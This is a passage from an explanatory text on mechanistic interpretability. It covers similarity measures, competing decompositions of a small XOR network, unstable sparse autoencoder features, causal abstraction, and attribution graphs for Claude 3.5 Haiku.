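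A representation's apparent shape also depends on how researchers analyze it. Networks that learn modular multiplication seemed to use nearly all frequencies, and some researchers took this to mean that the networks' algorithm was different and harder to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the researchers had used the wrong kind of wave. Modulo 5, for example, the first four powers of 2 are 2, 4, 3 and 1, so one can multiply 3 and 4 by adding their exponents, 3 and 2. The sum is 5, which is 1 modulo 4, so the product is 2¹, or 2. When the numbers were ordered by exponent, the representations again used few frequencies, and the algorithm turned out to be the addition of exponents.

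### Easy features and hard features

The networks that add can at least represent the same features. In most networks, several features share a layer, and the most conspicuous one need not be the most important. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned two unrelated yes-or-no classifications of the same inputs. The easy one depended on a weighted sum of the inputs, and the hard one was highly nonlinear. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which reported the experiments, says that the natural way to compute the hard one begins by counting how many of four inputs are 1.

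The network got both features right on every new example, and its output layer computed each as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations. But the easy feature explained more than 50 per cent of the variance in that hidden layer and the hard one about 5 per cent. Even the units that encoded the hard feature mostly responded more to the easy one. The XOR network's hidden layer has a similar imbalance between input a and the output.

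Such an imbalance distorts comparisons between networks. In representational similarity analysis, the network that had learned both classifications looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one, and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Even networks trained on the same hard task did not look particularly alike. In another experiment, networks trained on several hard tasks resembled networks trained on easier tasks more than they resembled each other.

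Lampinen and colleagues give two main reasons. The first is that networks tend to learn easy features first, and features learned earlier take up more of the variance. Training on the hard task first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The second is that a network can usually represent a nonlinear feature in several ways that cannot be converted into each other. For example, each of the two perceptron networks for XOR discards a distinction between inputs that the other keeps, so nobody could recover either representation from the other.

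Ignoring variance does not help much. Most of the variation in a layer may have no effect on the output, and a measure that gave every direction equal weight would mostly compare noise. Interventions help more, but researchers usually choose what to intervene on with tools that favour conspicuous features, so they may confirm that the easy feature matters and never test the hard one. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing the network's behaviour as fully as possible and checking which parts the known features explain. Here, that check would show that the easy feature cannot account for the second classification.

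They still see some value in similarity analysis. The network trained on both tasks looked like the ones trained on the easy task because it did share a computation with them. High similarity can be good evidence that two networks have something in common, but it is poor evidence of how much.

### Computing on encrypted values

Lampinen and colleagues also make a more extreme argument from cryptography. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. In a toy version, the secret key is 101. To encrypt a bit, one adds a small random even number and a random multiple of 101 to it. A 1 might become 1 + 6 + 707 = 714 one time and 1 + 10 + 404 = 415 another. To decrypt, one divides by 101 and checks whether the remainder is odd.

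Adding the two encrypted numbers gives 1,129, which leaves a remainder of 18. This is even, so the decrypted answer is 0, the XOR of 1 and 1. Multiplying them gives 296,310, which leaves a remainder of 77. This is odd, so the decrypted answer is 1, the AND of 1 and 1. A computer can combine such steps into longer calculations, as long as the random parts stay small enough. Someone who watched the calculation without the key would see large numbers with no obvious relation to the bits, even though every step was systematic.

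The argument shows that a system can use a feature without representing it in a form that a simple probe or similarity measure would detect, but it gives no reason to think that trained networks do this. Lampinen and colleagues note that computing on encrypted data is too slow for many practical purposes, and suggest that similar pressures may push brains and networks towards simpler representations. Their experiments raise a milder but more realistic worry, because the hard feature was easy to read but most analyses favoured the other feature.

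### When the function fixes the representation

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out mathematically how far a network's function determines its representations. They studied networks with two layers of weights and no activation function:

ŷ = W₂W₁x.

The hidden representation is h = W₁x. Such a network can compute only linear functions, but it can compute each of them in many ways. For any invertible matrix Q,

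W₂W₁x = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x,

so one can replace h with Qh and let the second layer undo the change. If Q makes one hidden unit ten times as active, the unit's outgoing weights shrink to a tenth and the output stays the same, but the unit now dominates every distance between inputs. Braun and colleagues show that the freedom is nearly complete. In one of their examples, the hidden vectors for a set of items form the outline of an elephant, and the network still gives the right answer for every item.

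They then ask what would remove this freedom. Performing well on new data does not, and neither does being robust to noise in the inputs. Both depend only on the function as a whole, and many different pairs of weight matrices give the same function. But the representation is constrained if the network keeps its weights small, in either of two senses:

- The network minimises ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖², the sum of its squared weights.
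- It minimises ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², where W₁X contains the hidden activations for all the training inputs. These are exactly the networks that suffer least from noise in their weights.

In both cases the training data fix the hidden representation except for rotations and reflections, which leave all distances unchanged. The simplest example is a network with one unit in each layer that has to learn ŷ = 4x, so w₁w₂ = 4. A small error in w₁ changes the output in proportion to w₂, and a small error in w₂ changes it in proportion to w₁. The expected squared error in the output therefore grows with w₁² + w₂². The sum is 17 for the weights 1 and 4, but only 8 for 2 and 2. The most robust network has weights that are both 2 or both −2, and the distances between its hidden activations are the same either way.

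Real networks may come fairly close to these conditions. Nanda and colleagues used weight decay, a common training technique that penalises large weights, and gradient descent may favour small weights even without it. This could help explain why separately trained networks often end up with similar representations. However, the two conditions generally lead to different tables of similarities, so two networks with the same function match perfectly only if they both meet the same condition.

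The proofs cover linear networks. For nonlinear ones, Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network to recognise handwritten digits, then reshaped its hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing its answer for any training image. They also altered networks without changing their function, for instance by adding units with outgoing weights of zero, like h3 in the XOR network. Noise in the weights harmed these enlarged networks sooner than the originals, which fits the linear theory. But small weights do not guarantee a unique representation in a nonlinear network. The two perceptron networks for XOR can have weights of exactly the same sizes and still have different tables of distances.

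### How similarity measures do in tests

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) tests similarity measures against differences in what networks do. It describes two basic tests, one of which checks whether a measure responds to the removal of components of a representation that affect probing accuracy. The popular measures failed at least one of these tests. The paper then checked whether networks with larger measured differences also differed more in behaviour. Sometimes they did, and a measure could help predict how networks would perform on unfamiliar kinds of data. But on one set of networks, no measure did significantly better than chance.

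Later work has not identified a clearly best measure. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports that in the first results from ReSi, a newer benchmark, no measure did well across all tests and types of data. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) describes how CKA can indicate similarity that isn't there when a layer has many units compared with the number of inputs. The paper also says that none of the usual measures suits representations that lie on strongly curved surfaces.

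### What geometry can still establish

Geometry does support some inferences about mechanism. The safest is ruling a mechanism out, as with the two perceptron networks, because later layers cannot use a distinction that is missing from the layer they depend on. The inference is weaker but still useful when a layer places two inputs close together but keeps them distinct. For example, two numbers that lie nearly opposite each other on the circle have a midpoint near its centre, so a network that relied on midpoints from one circle should fail on such pairs, and the constant-attention network did.

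Under the conditions that Braun and colleagues identified, where two linear networks saw the same inputs and both have the smallest possible weights, a difference between their similarity tables means that they compute different functions. Even then, networks that compute different functions can have the same table, because reversing the sign of every output leaves the table unchanged. In nonlinear networks, researchers cannot safely infer from the tables either that the functions differ or that they are the same, as the two XOR networks show. Researchers who want to conclude that two networks work differently need something like the tests of Zhong and colleagues, which measure how the output responds to the inputs.

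The shape of a representation can also suggest a mechanism. Numbers would be very unlikely to form neat circles in a network that made no use of angles, so Nanda and colleagues were right to treat the circles as a clue. But individual circles can be misleading. Besides its three main circles, the constant-attention network of Zhong and colleagues had three others that were just as visible. The network reached 99.7 per cent accuracy with the main circles alone and 16.7 per cent with the others alone. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the extra circles formed early in training, to cover the pairs that the main ones got wrong, and then lost most of their influence as weight decay pruned the network. If so, their shape is evidence of what the network once did, and checking whether it still does so requires examining the later weights or intervening on the network.

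## Whether there is one correct set of parts

A researcher who describes a network in terms of circles, units or dictionary features has chosen one way to decompose it into parts. Structural transparency requires knowing how the parts are related, so it seems to presuppose that there is a fact about what the parts are. If several decompositions fit a network and imply different relations, it is unclear which relations someone would have to know.

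### Exact accounts of the XOR network

The output of the XOR network is y = h1 − 2·h2, where h1 counts the inputs that are 1 and h2 is 1 only when both are. If one calls their activations SUM and AND, then

y = SUM − 2·AND.

But one can also define OR = h1 − h2, which is 1 when at least one input is 1 and otherwise 0. The same output is then

y = OR − AND.

| a | b | SUM | OR | AND | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
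| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both equations are exact, but they give different values for AND's contribution. Raising AND by 1 lowers y by 2 if SUM stays fixed, but by only 1 if OR stays fixed, because keeping h1 − h2 the same while h2 rises means raising h1 as well. The contribution can be any number, since the other part can be h1 + k·h2 for any k, and raising AND by 1 with that part fixed lowers y by 2 + k. When k is −2, the other part is XOR itself and AND contributes nothing.

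These accounts are compatible, since each is true if one says what stays fixed, and anyone who knows one equation can derive the others. But whether "AND lowers the output by 2" is true depends on what else stays fixed.

The idle unit allows a stranger account. Let ONLY-A = h3 − h2 and ONLY-B = h1 − h2 − h3. On the four inputs, ONLY-A is 1 exactly when a is the only input that is 1, and ONLY-B does the same for b. Adding them cancels h3 and gives

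y = ONLY-A + ONLY-B.

The network therefore also fits the rule "only the first or only the second", which seemed to belong to a different perceptron network. This account is also exact, but it is harder to accept because it uses h3 to distinguish (1, 0) from (0, 1), a difference that never affects the output. The direction that reads ONLY-A is the same v that produced a misleading patching result earlier.

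The actual units are a reason to prefer SUM and AND, because unit h1 computes SUM, whereas OR exists only as a difference between two units. No single ReLU unit connected to a and b could output OR. To output 1 for the three inputs other than (0, 0), it would need a bias of 1, and it would then output 1 for (0, 0) as well. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) call the idea that networks encode information in their neurons in this way the "privileged bases hypothesis". They consider most of the evidence for it indirect, such as unusually large activations that line up with single neurons.

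The argument from units weakens when a feature spans many of them. If SUM were a weighted sum of a hundred activations, OR would be another weighted sum of the same activations, and no single unit would compute either one. The argument also weakens where no activation function acts on each entry separately, which is mostly true of the vector that a language model keeps for each token. As in the linear networks of Braun and colleagues, one could largely rotate this vector and adjust the weights around it without changing the output, so there is little reason to treat its individual entries as the real parts.

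### Counting the explanations of small networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual criteria of mechanistic interpretability single out one explanation. They borrowed the term "identifiable" from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. They define an explanation as an algorithm and a place in the network where it runs. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to list the candidate explanations, and they searched for these in two ways.

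In one search, the researchers looked for circuits first. They ran every subnetwork as if it were a complete network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's units as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that agreed with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 labelings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

The other search began with two algorithms, "at least one but not both" and "only the first or only the second", and looked for groups of units that could carry out their steps. The test was the interchange intervention, a form of patching applied to both the algorithm and the network. The researcher takes one variable's value from the algorithm's run on a source input and inserts it into a run on a base input, then does the same with the matching units in the network. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of cases in which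 the two outputs agree. Méloux and colleagues found 159 ways to place the algorithms in the network with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm, so a single trained network passed as an implementation of both.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one placement. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

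These counts exaggerate the disagreement, because many of the explanations differ only trivially. In the XOR network used here, both {h1, h2} and {h1, h2, h3} compute the right answer, so they would count as two circuits although h3 does nothing. Méloux and colleagues also describe a second trained XOR network in detail, in which 4 of 56 candidate formulas fitted. Two of them were

¬(A ∧ B) ∧ (A ∨ B) and ¬((A ∧ B) ∨ ¬(A ∨ B)),

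where ¬ means "not", ∧ "and" and ∨ "or". These are equivalent by a basic law of logic, and their placements use the same units. They differ only in whether a unit's high activation counts as true or false. The other two formulas add a redundant step, so all four amount to "at least one but not both".

The choice of test can also allow too many explanations. If a researcher checks only whether the XOR network's output is above one half, she can treat h1 as OR instead of SUM, counting any activation above 0 as true, and every interchange intervention will agree. This is because the output is never above 0 when h2 is 1, and when h2 is 0, the output is above one half exactly when h1 is at least 1. Comparing exact outputs separates the two labels. Inserting h1 from (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) gives an output of 2, as SUM predicts, while OR predicts 1.

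Even so, the two algorithms that fitted the first network are different, and the exact equation for ONLY-A and ONLY-B shows that a stricter output test would not always separate them.

### Dictionaries that change from run to run

Many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would discover a network's true features and so settle the choice of parts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this by training two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The autoencoders had 32,768 features each, saw the same data in the same order, and differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible on average. They counted a pair as shared if the cosine between its directions was at least 0.7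 in both the encoder and the decoder.

Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. In a larger model, Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per dictionary, 30 per cent were shared. When the researchers trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the features in any one autoencoder appeared in none of the others. Many of the unshared features had clear interpretations. For example, one dictionary had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its closest match in the other dictionary responded to fragments of longer words. Dictionaries agreed less when they were larger and more when they were trained for longer.

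In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on a layer of GPT-2 to see which features reappear. About 52 per cent of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. Removing stable features did more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing four times as many unstable ones.

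Together, the unstable features occupied a lower-dimensional region of the activation space that was much the same in every run, although the directions within it varied, so they were not simply noise. To see how this could happen, the researchers built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 features in nearly every run. The features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true ones poorly.

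The XOR network has the same ambiguity. SUM and AND divide the plane of h1 and h2 in one way, and OR and AND divide it in another. Raising AND adds (0, 1) to (h1, h2) if SUM is held fixed, and (1, 1) if OR is held fixed. The cosine between these directions is 0.71, so with a threshold of 0.7 they would count as the same feature, even though raising AND lowers the output by twice as much in one case as in the other. Two dictionaries can therefore have matching features but differ in how those features relate to the output.

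### Features that split

The size of a dictionary also affects its features. A larger dictionary often has several specific features where a smaller one has a single general feature, which researchers call feature splitting. Sometimes the general feature remains but has exceptions. Paulo and Belrose mention dictionaries in which a feature for words beginning with L doesn't respond to "lion" because "lion" has its own feature.

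Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes along six perpendicular directions. A dictionary with six features can describe a red circle as "red" plus "circle", while one with nine can give each combination of colour and shape its own direction. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the sparsity penalty favours nine features if the dictionary has room for them, just as it favours merging features that always occur together. The nine features don't directly show that a red circle and a red square have something in common.

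Training a second autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary can recover the shared element. Leask (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* and found that features from large dictionaries often decompose into combinations of features from smaller ones. Leask also inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some captured new information and improved the smaller dictionary, while others only replaced features it already had. The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete, and the features in the larger ones were not basic units.

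### The strong feature hypothesis

These findings bear on what some researchers call the strong feature hypothesis, the view that every intermediate quantity in a network's computation corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that each of these directions has a single meaning people can understand. If this were true, a long enough list of features would describe the network completely. Paulo and Belrose report that some researchers hoped to use such a list to check, for example, that a model will never lie. The weaker claim that networks represent many properties along directions has good support, including evidence from linear probes that classify Othello discs as "mine" or "yours".

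Critics doubt that the world comes divided into simple features. "Dog" could be one feature, or a combination of features, one for each breed. Adding features doesn't resolve this, because a large enough dictionary could reconstruct every activation vector in its training data by giving each one its own direction, without explaining anything.

Some quantities may also have a clear role in a computation but no meaning in terms of the input. For example, a program that repeats a step needs a counter, and someone who looked only at the inputs that raised the counter might never work out what it was. Some of a system's knowledge may also not correspond to any internal quantity. A chess program may choose one move over another because it searched many moves ahead, without any part of it representing the reason. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "tacit" for knowledge that a system has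 only through its complex dispositions to behave in certain ways.

The instability of dictionaries is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it may seem. The artificial data of Gerasimov and colleagues had a correct list of 100 features, and the autoencoders still failed to recover 20 of them. Instability therefore shows that one shouldn't treat a single dictionary as the list of a network's true features, but such a list could still exist. The possibility of tacit knowledge is a more serious objection, because no improvement in autoencoders would remove it.

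### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a formal account of when a high-level algorithm describes a network. It does not require the parts to be units or dictionary features. The algorithm is a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones, and a map τ translates the network's activations into values of these variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every permitted intervention,

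τ(network after the intervention) = algorithm after the corresponding intervention.

In practice, researchers test this with interchange interventions.

The strictest version of causal abstraction assigns each variable its own units, without overlap. SUM and AND meet this condition, but OR and AND do not, since both depend on h2. Later versions let researchers first transform each layer with an invertible function φ, called an alignment map. For OR and AND, the map is φ(h1, h2) = (h1 − h2, h2). Suppose a researcher inserts AND from (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1). The transformed activations change from (1, 0) to (1, 1), which corresponds to h1 = 2 and h2 = 1. The output is 0, as OR − AND predicts. Researchers can therefore use causal abstraction to make both accounts precise, but not to choose between them.

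Most researchers allow only linear alignment maps, but the definition doesn't require this. Sutter and colleagues proved that without this limit, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task, under a few assumptions. The most important is that no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer. They show that this is almost certainly true of transformers with random weights, ignoring rounding. The other assumptions are fairly mild, such as that the network has enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.

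Roughly speaking, if every activation vector identifies its input, a complicated enough map can work like a lookup table. It can give each variable whatever value the algorithm would compute for that input, and turn altered values back into activations that produce the required output. In the XOR network, h3 makes this possible by distinguishing (1, 0) from (0, 1), which would otherwise have the same hidden vector. Even a linear map can then define ONLY-A and ONLY-B, which no map could do without h3. More algorithms will fit a layer that retains more unused information.

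The researchers then tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. In one task, a language model reads a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and must continue with "Juana". Only the two larger Pythia models they tested could do this. With a nonlinear map, an algorithm for the task nevertheless fitted the smaller models, and it fitted models of every size perfectly when their weights were still random. The fit with linear maps followed the models' actual performance more closely. In another task, however, IIA for one algorithm stayed near 50 per cent even with a nonlinear map, probably because the map was not powerful enough.

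This problem is familiar in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that on a naive theory of what it means to carry out a computation, nearly any physical system carries out nearly any computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes the usual response, which is to place stricter requirements on the mapping between system and computation, for example that it preserve causal and counterfactual relations. David Chalmers also required every component of the computational state to have its own counterpart in the system. The theorem suggests that causal requirements are not enough if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated.

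### Descriptions at different grains

Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that a network has "One True Decomposition". Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells, and they choose a level based on what they want to know, not on which one is correct. On this view, feature splitting is no more puzzling than an organ being made of cells, and researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

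This seems right about red circles. The network represents both "red" and "red circle", and anyone who knows how the two are related loses nothing by using either. The view is less helpful for competing explanations at the same level of detail, since Méloux and colleagues held the purpose and the kind of simplification fixed and still found different algorithms. Saying that both are useful doesn't settle whether a network distinguishes (1, 0) from (0, 1) on the way to its answer.

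Structural transparency is compatible with several true decompositions. Creel requires knowledge of the subcomponents and their relations, but her definition doesn't imply that a program can have only one useful diagram. When there are several decompositions, a claim about a relation has to specify which one it refers to, just as a claim about AND has to specify whether SUM or OR stays fixed. Someone who knows several decompositions also needs to know how to translate between them, or she will have separate facts instead of an account of one network.

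### Settling for prediction and control

Some researchers would give up the search for the right parts. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition", and Leask suggests choosing its size to suit the task. Méloux and colleagues consider whether explanations only need to help people predict or control a network. They point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics involve different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

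This policy is sensible for many purposes. A person who switches off gender features in a classifier can measure whether the classifier improves, and doesn't need to know whether another dictionary would divide gender differently. But the policy gives up on structural transparency. An engineer could use ONLY-A and ONLY-B to predict and control the XOR network without error, and still believe that the network works by telling its two inputs apart.

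Prediction is also a stricter standard than it seems. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear maps failed when tested on names that had not occurred in training, so even someone who cares only about usefulness has a reason to reject them.

### Narrowing the choice

Testing on new inputs might reduce the number of acceptable decompositions, and so might preferring simpler ones. But Méloux and colleagues found that more than one explanation remains even after choosing the sparsest circuit, and they doubt that a single extra unit is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They think it is more promising to require that an explanation cover all of a network's states, or show that whatever it leaves out makes no difference.

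Limiting alignment maps to linear ones excludes lookup tables, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be, and they recommend deciding case by case. Linearity is not enough anyway, because ONLY-A and ONLY-B in the XOR network are both linear. Both rely on h3, however, so they would fail a check that every component of a direction affects the output. SUM and AND would pass this check, which also rules out v.

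Checking whether features are stable across training runs also detects a failure that interpretability scores miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, but automatic methods could still give many features plausible interpretations. However, a method with a consistent bias would also give stable results. Autoencoders with the original sparsity penalty had almost no unstable features, but they reconstructed GPT-2's activations less accurately than newer ones that keep only the largest coefficients.

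If the decompositions that meet these criteria all translate into one another, structural transparency does not require choosing between them. The parts might then be whole regions of activation space rather than single directions. In the XOR network, for example, the plane of h1 and h2 would be one part. Someone could identify this part and know that the output depends on it without knowing how the network computes XOR. She would also need the equation for y within the plane, which she could write in terms of either SUM and AND or OR and AND.

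## Whether the known relations add up to an account of the whole network

Someone can know how a few parts of a network are related and still know very little about the network. Creel's requirement that an account cover the whole system is meant to exclude this case. If tracing one path were enough, she says, transparency would depend on "the luck of the simplest path". The most detailed tracing of a commercial language model so far works on one prompt at a time, which makes it a good test of her requirement. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. For each prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how features contribute to one another and to the model's next word.

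### Replacing the neurons

A transformer language model alternates between attention, which moves information between tokens, and blocks of ordinary neurons, which process each token's vector separately. A sparse autoencoder describes a vector at one point in this sequence, but the neurons between one point and the next remain just as hard to interpret. A transcoder learns to predict a block's output from its input, so its features can replace the block's neurons.

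Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's neurons and all later ones. If x(ℓ) is a token's vector at layer ℓ, the activations of the features there are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W(ℓ)·x(ℓ)),

where JumpReLU replaces any value below a learned threshold with 0. The predicted output of the layer's neurons adds up contributions from all the features so far:

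ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ)·a(1) + D(2→ℓ)·a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ)·a(ℓ).

Training minimises the squared error of these predictions in all layers, plus a sparsity penalty like that of a sparse autoencoder.

The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7 per cent. For an 18-layer research model, 10 million features brought the error down to 11.5 per cent. These errors build up when features replace the neurons in every layer. When the researchers ran the 18-layer model in this form, its most likely next token matched the original's on only 50 per cent of test prompts. (They had left out the easy cases, where the original was more than 80 per cent confident.)

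The substitute is a poor guide to the original because it gives a different answer half the time, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model, record how far each predicted output is from the true one, and add these differences back as constant error terms. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from the others, and the factors by which the model rescales its vectors. The result, called the local replacement model, reproduces every activation and output exactly. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and may diverge from it elsewhere.

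### Computing the graph

With attention and rescaling held fixed, the features' thresholds are the only nonlinear steps left. The contribution of a source feature s to the input of a target feature t is then a simple product,

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activation of s on this prompt and w(s→t) adds up all the direct routes from s to t, including those that pass through attention to another token. These products are the edges of the graph. The total input to a feature is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. Besides features, the graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the possible next tokens.

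In the XOR network, the edges into the output for the input (1, 1) are 2 from h1, −2 from h2 and 0 from h3, which add up to 0. For the input (1, 0), they are 1, 0 and 0.

A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. To find the ones that matter, the researchers make all edges positive and rescale them so that the edges into each node sum to 1. If M is the resulting table of edges, then

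B = M + M² + M³ + …

gives the influence of each node on every other along paths of one step, two steps and so on. They keep the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. This typically removes nine nodes out of ten and about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained. Even then hundreds of nodes can remain, so the researchers group features with similar roles by hand.

In one example, the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas contribute to features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to favour the answer "Austin". The graph also has direct edges from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

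### Checking it against the original

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers test the graph by intervening on the original model. They change the activations of a group of features, often by reversing their sign, and feed the difference into the original model's layers. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unaffected, which matches the graph. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

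The results for arithmetic were less consistent. For 36 + 59, the graph has one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the 6 in 36 made the model answer 98, as if it had kept the tens digit of 95 and worked out the last digit from 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

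Across many pairs of features, the influence of one feature on the other in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first from the original model. The researchers also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. They differed more in later layers, especially in size.

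Some agreement is also automatic, because the intervention holds the altered values in place over a range of layers, and within that range features respond as the graph predicts. The researchers usually chose the range that gave the largest effect and kept attention fixed during these tests too. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's actual output. This seems right, since it is hard to see how an artifact of the method would make the model output the capital of California.

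### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in these cases, they say, they describe only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, but they had little reason to make the estimate too low.

The account fails partly because of error terms, which contribute to other nodes but have no incoming edges, so the explanation stops wherever a path reaches one. Ameisen and colleagues measure this loss with two scores. The completeness score is the share of input to the graph's influential nodes that does not come from error terms. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens. Before pruning, one example graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, so 39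 per cent of the influence on the output began in error terms that nobody can interpret.

The replacement score is lower because gaps accumulate. If each step of a path accounts for 80 per cent of its input, two steps account for 64 per cent. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the same prompt had nearly the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. Cross-layer features probably score higher because they shorten the paths, from an average of 3.7 steps to 2.3 on another prompt. But the shorter paths may not be the ones the model follows. For a prompt about Denmark's capital, the separate transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, which the cross-layer version did not show. If the original model does this, the cross-layer graph is less faithful to it despite being more complete.

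Holding attention fixed leaves a different kind of gap, because the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. One prompt mentions Aunt Sally and later ends on the word "Aunt". The graph traces the answer "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended to that token because it followed "Aunt". When Haiku correctly chose 1945 from a list of dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer to the letter of that option and didn't show how the model identified the correct date. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many such cases their graphs are "essentially useless".

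The graphs also omit inactive features, though their inactivity can matter to the explanation. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default. Features for familiar names, such as Michael Jordan, suppress them. Explaining why the model answers at all requires knowing why those features are inactive, but the graph won't include them unless a researcher already suspects their role and adds them. Similarly, in the XOR network, h2 is inactive on the input (1, 0), so its weight of −2 doesn't appear in the graph.

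### Structure or a single run

An attribution graph provides run transparency in most respects, because it applies to one prompt, and its error terms and attention patterns change with the next. But it also shows which parts contributed to which others, and Creel criticized traces for leaving this out.

In the formula for an edge, the activation a(s) describes the run, while the weight w(s→t) partly describes structure. Where s reaches t without passing through attention, the weight depends only on the learned output weights of s and input weights of t, so it is the same for every prompt. Where the route passes through attention, the weight also depends on how strongly one token attended to another in that run. A graph therefore provides run transparency and some structural transparency, but the structural findings can be attributed only to the replacement model until an intervention confirms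 them in the original.

How much of a network's structure a run reveals depends on how many parts are active. In the XOR network, the input (1, 1) activates every part. Dividing each edge by the activation of its source then gives all the weights, so one graph and the biases are enough to reconstruct the network. In Haiku, only 235 of 30 million features are active, fewer than one in 100,000. Creel's objection to tracing single paths seemed weaker for a plain feed-forward network, because such a network uses all its weights on every run. But the objection applies in full when the network is described by sparse features, because each run then involves only a tiny fraction of them.

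Her remark about luck also applies here, because the prompts for which the method worked are not a random sample of what Haiku does. The method tends to work when the interesting step happens outside attention and the transcoder has suitable features. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is biased, and present their cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts.

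### Weights that hold for every input

Ameisen and colleagues say that circuit research should aim for interpretable units joined by interpretable connections that hold globally, and that their own work offers only "a locally valid attribution graph". The obvious way to go further is to drop the activations and study the weights. For two features connected without attention, the weight is

V(s→t) = (sum of what s writes to the layers before t) · (what t reads),

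where the dot stands for a dot product. Nobody needs to run the model to calculate it.

Most of these weights are misleading. Millions of features share a vector with far fewer dimensions, so the direction one feature writes along nearly always overlaps with the direction another reads along. Suppose s writes along (0.6, 0.8) and t reads along (1, 0). The weight is 0.6, but if t's other inputs keep it well below its threshold whenever s is active, the weight has no effect. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. When they listed the largest weights of a feature for naming a game, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

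They tried to filter out interference by using how often features are active together:

adjusted weight = V(s→t) · E[a(s)·a(t)] / E[a(t)],

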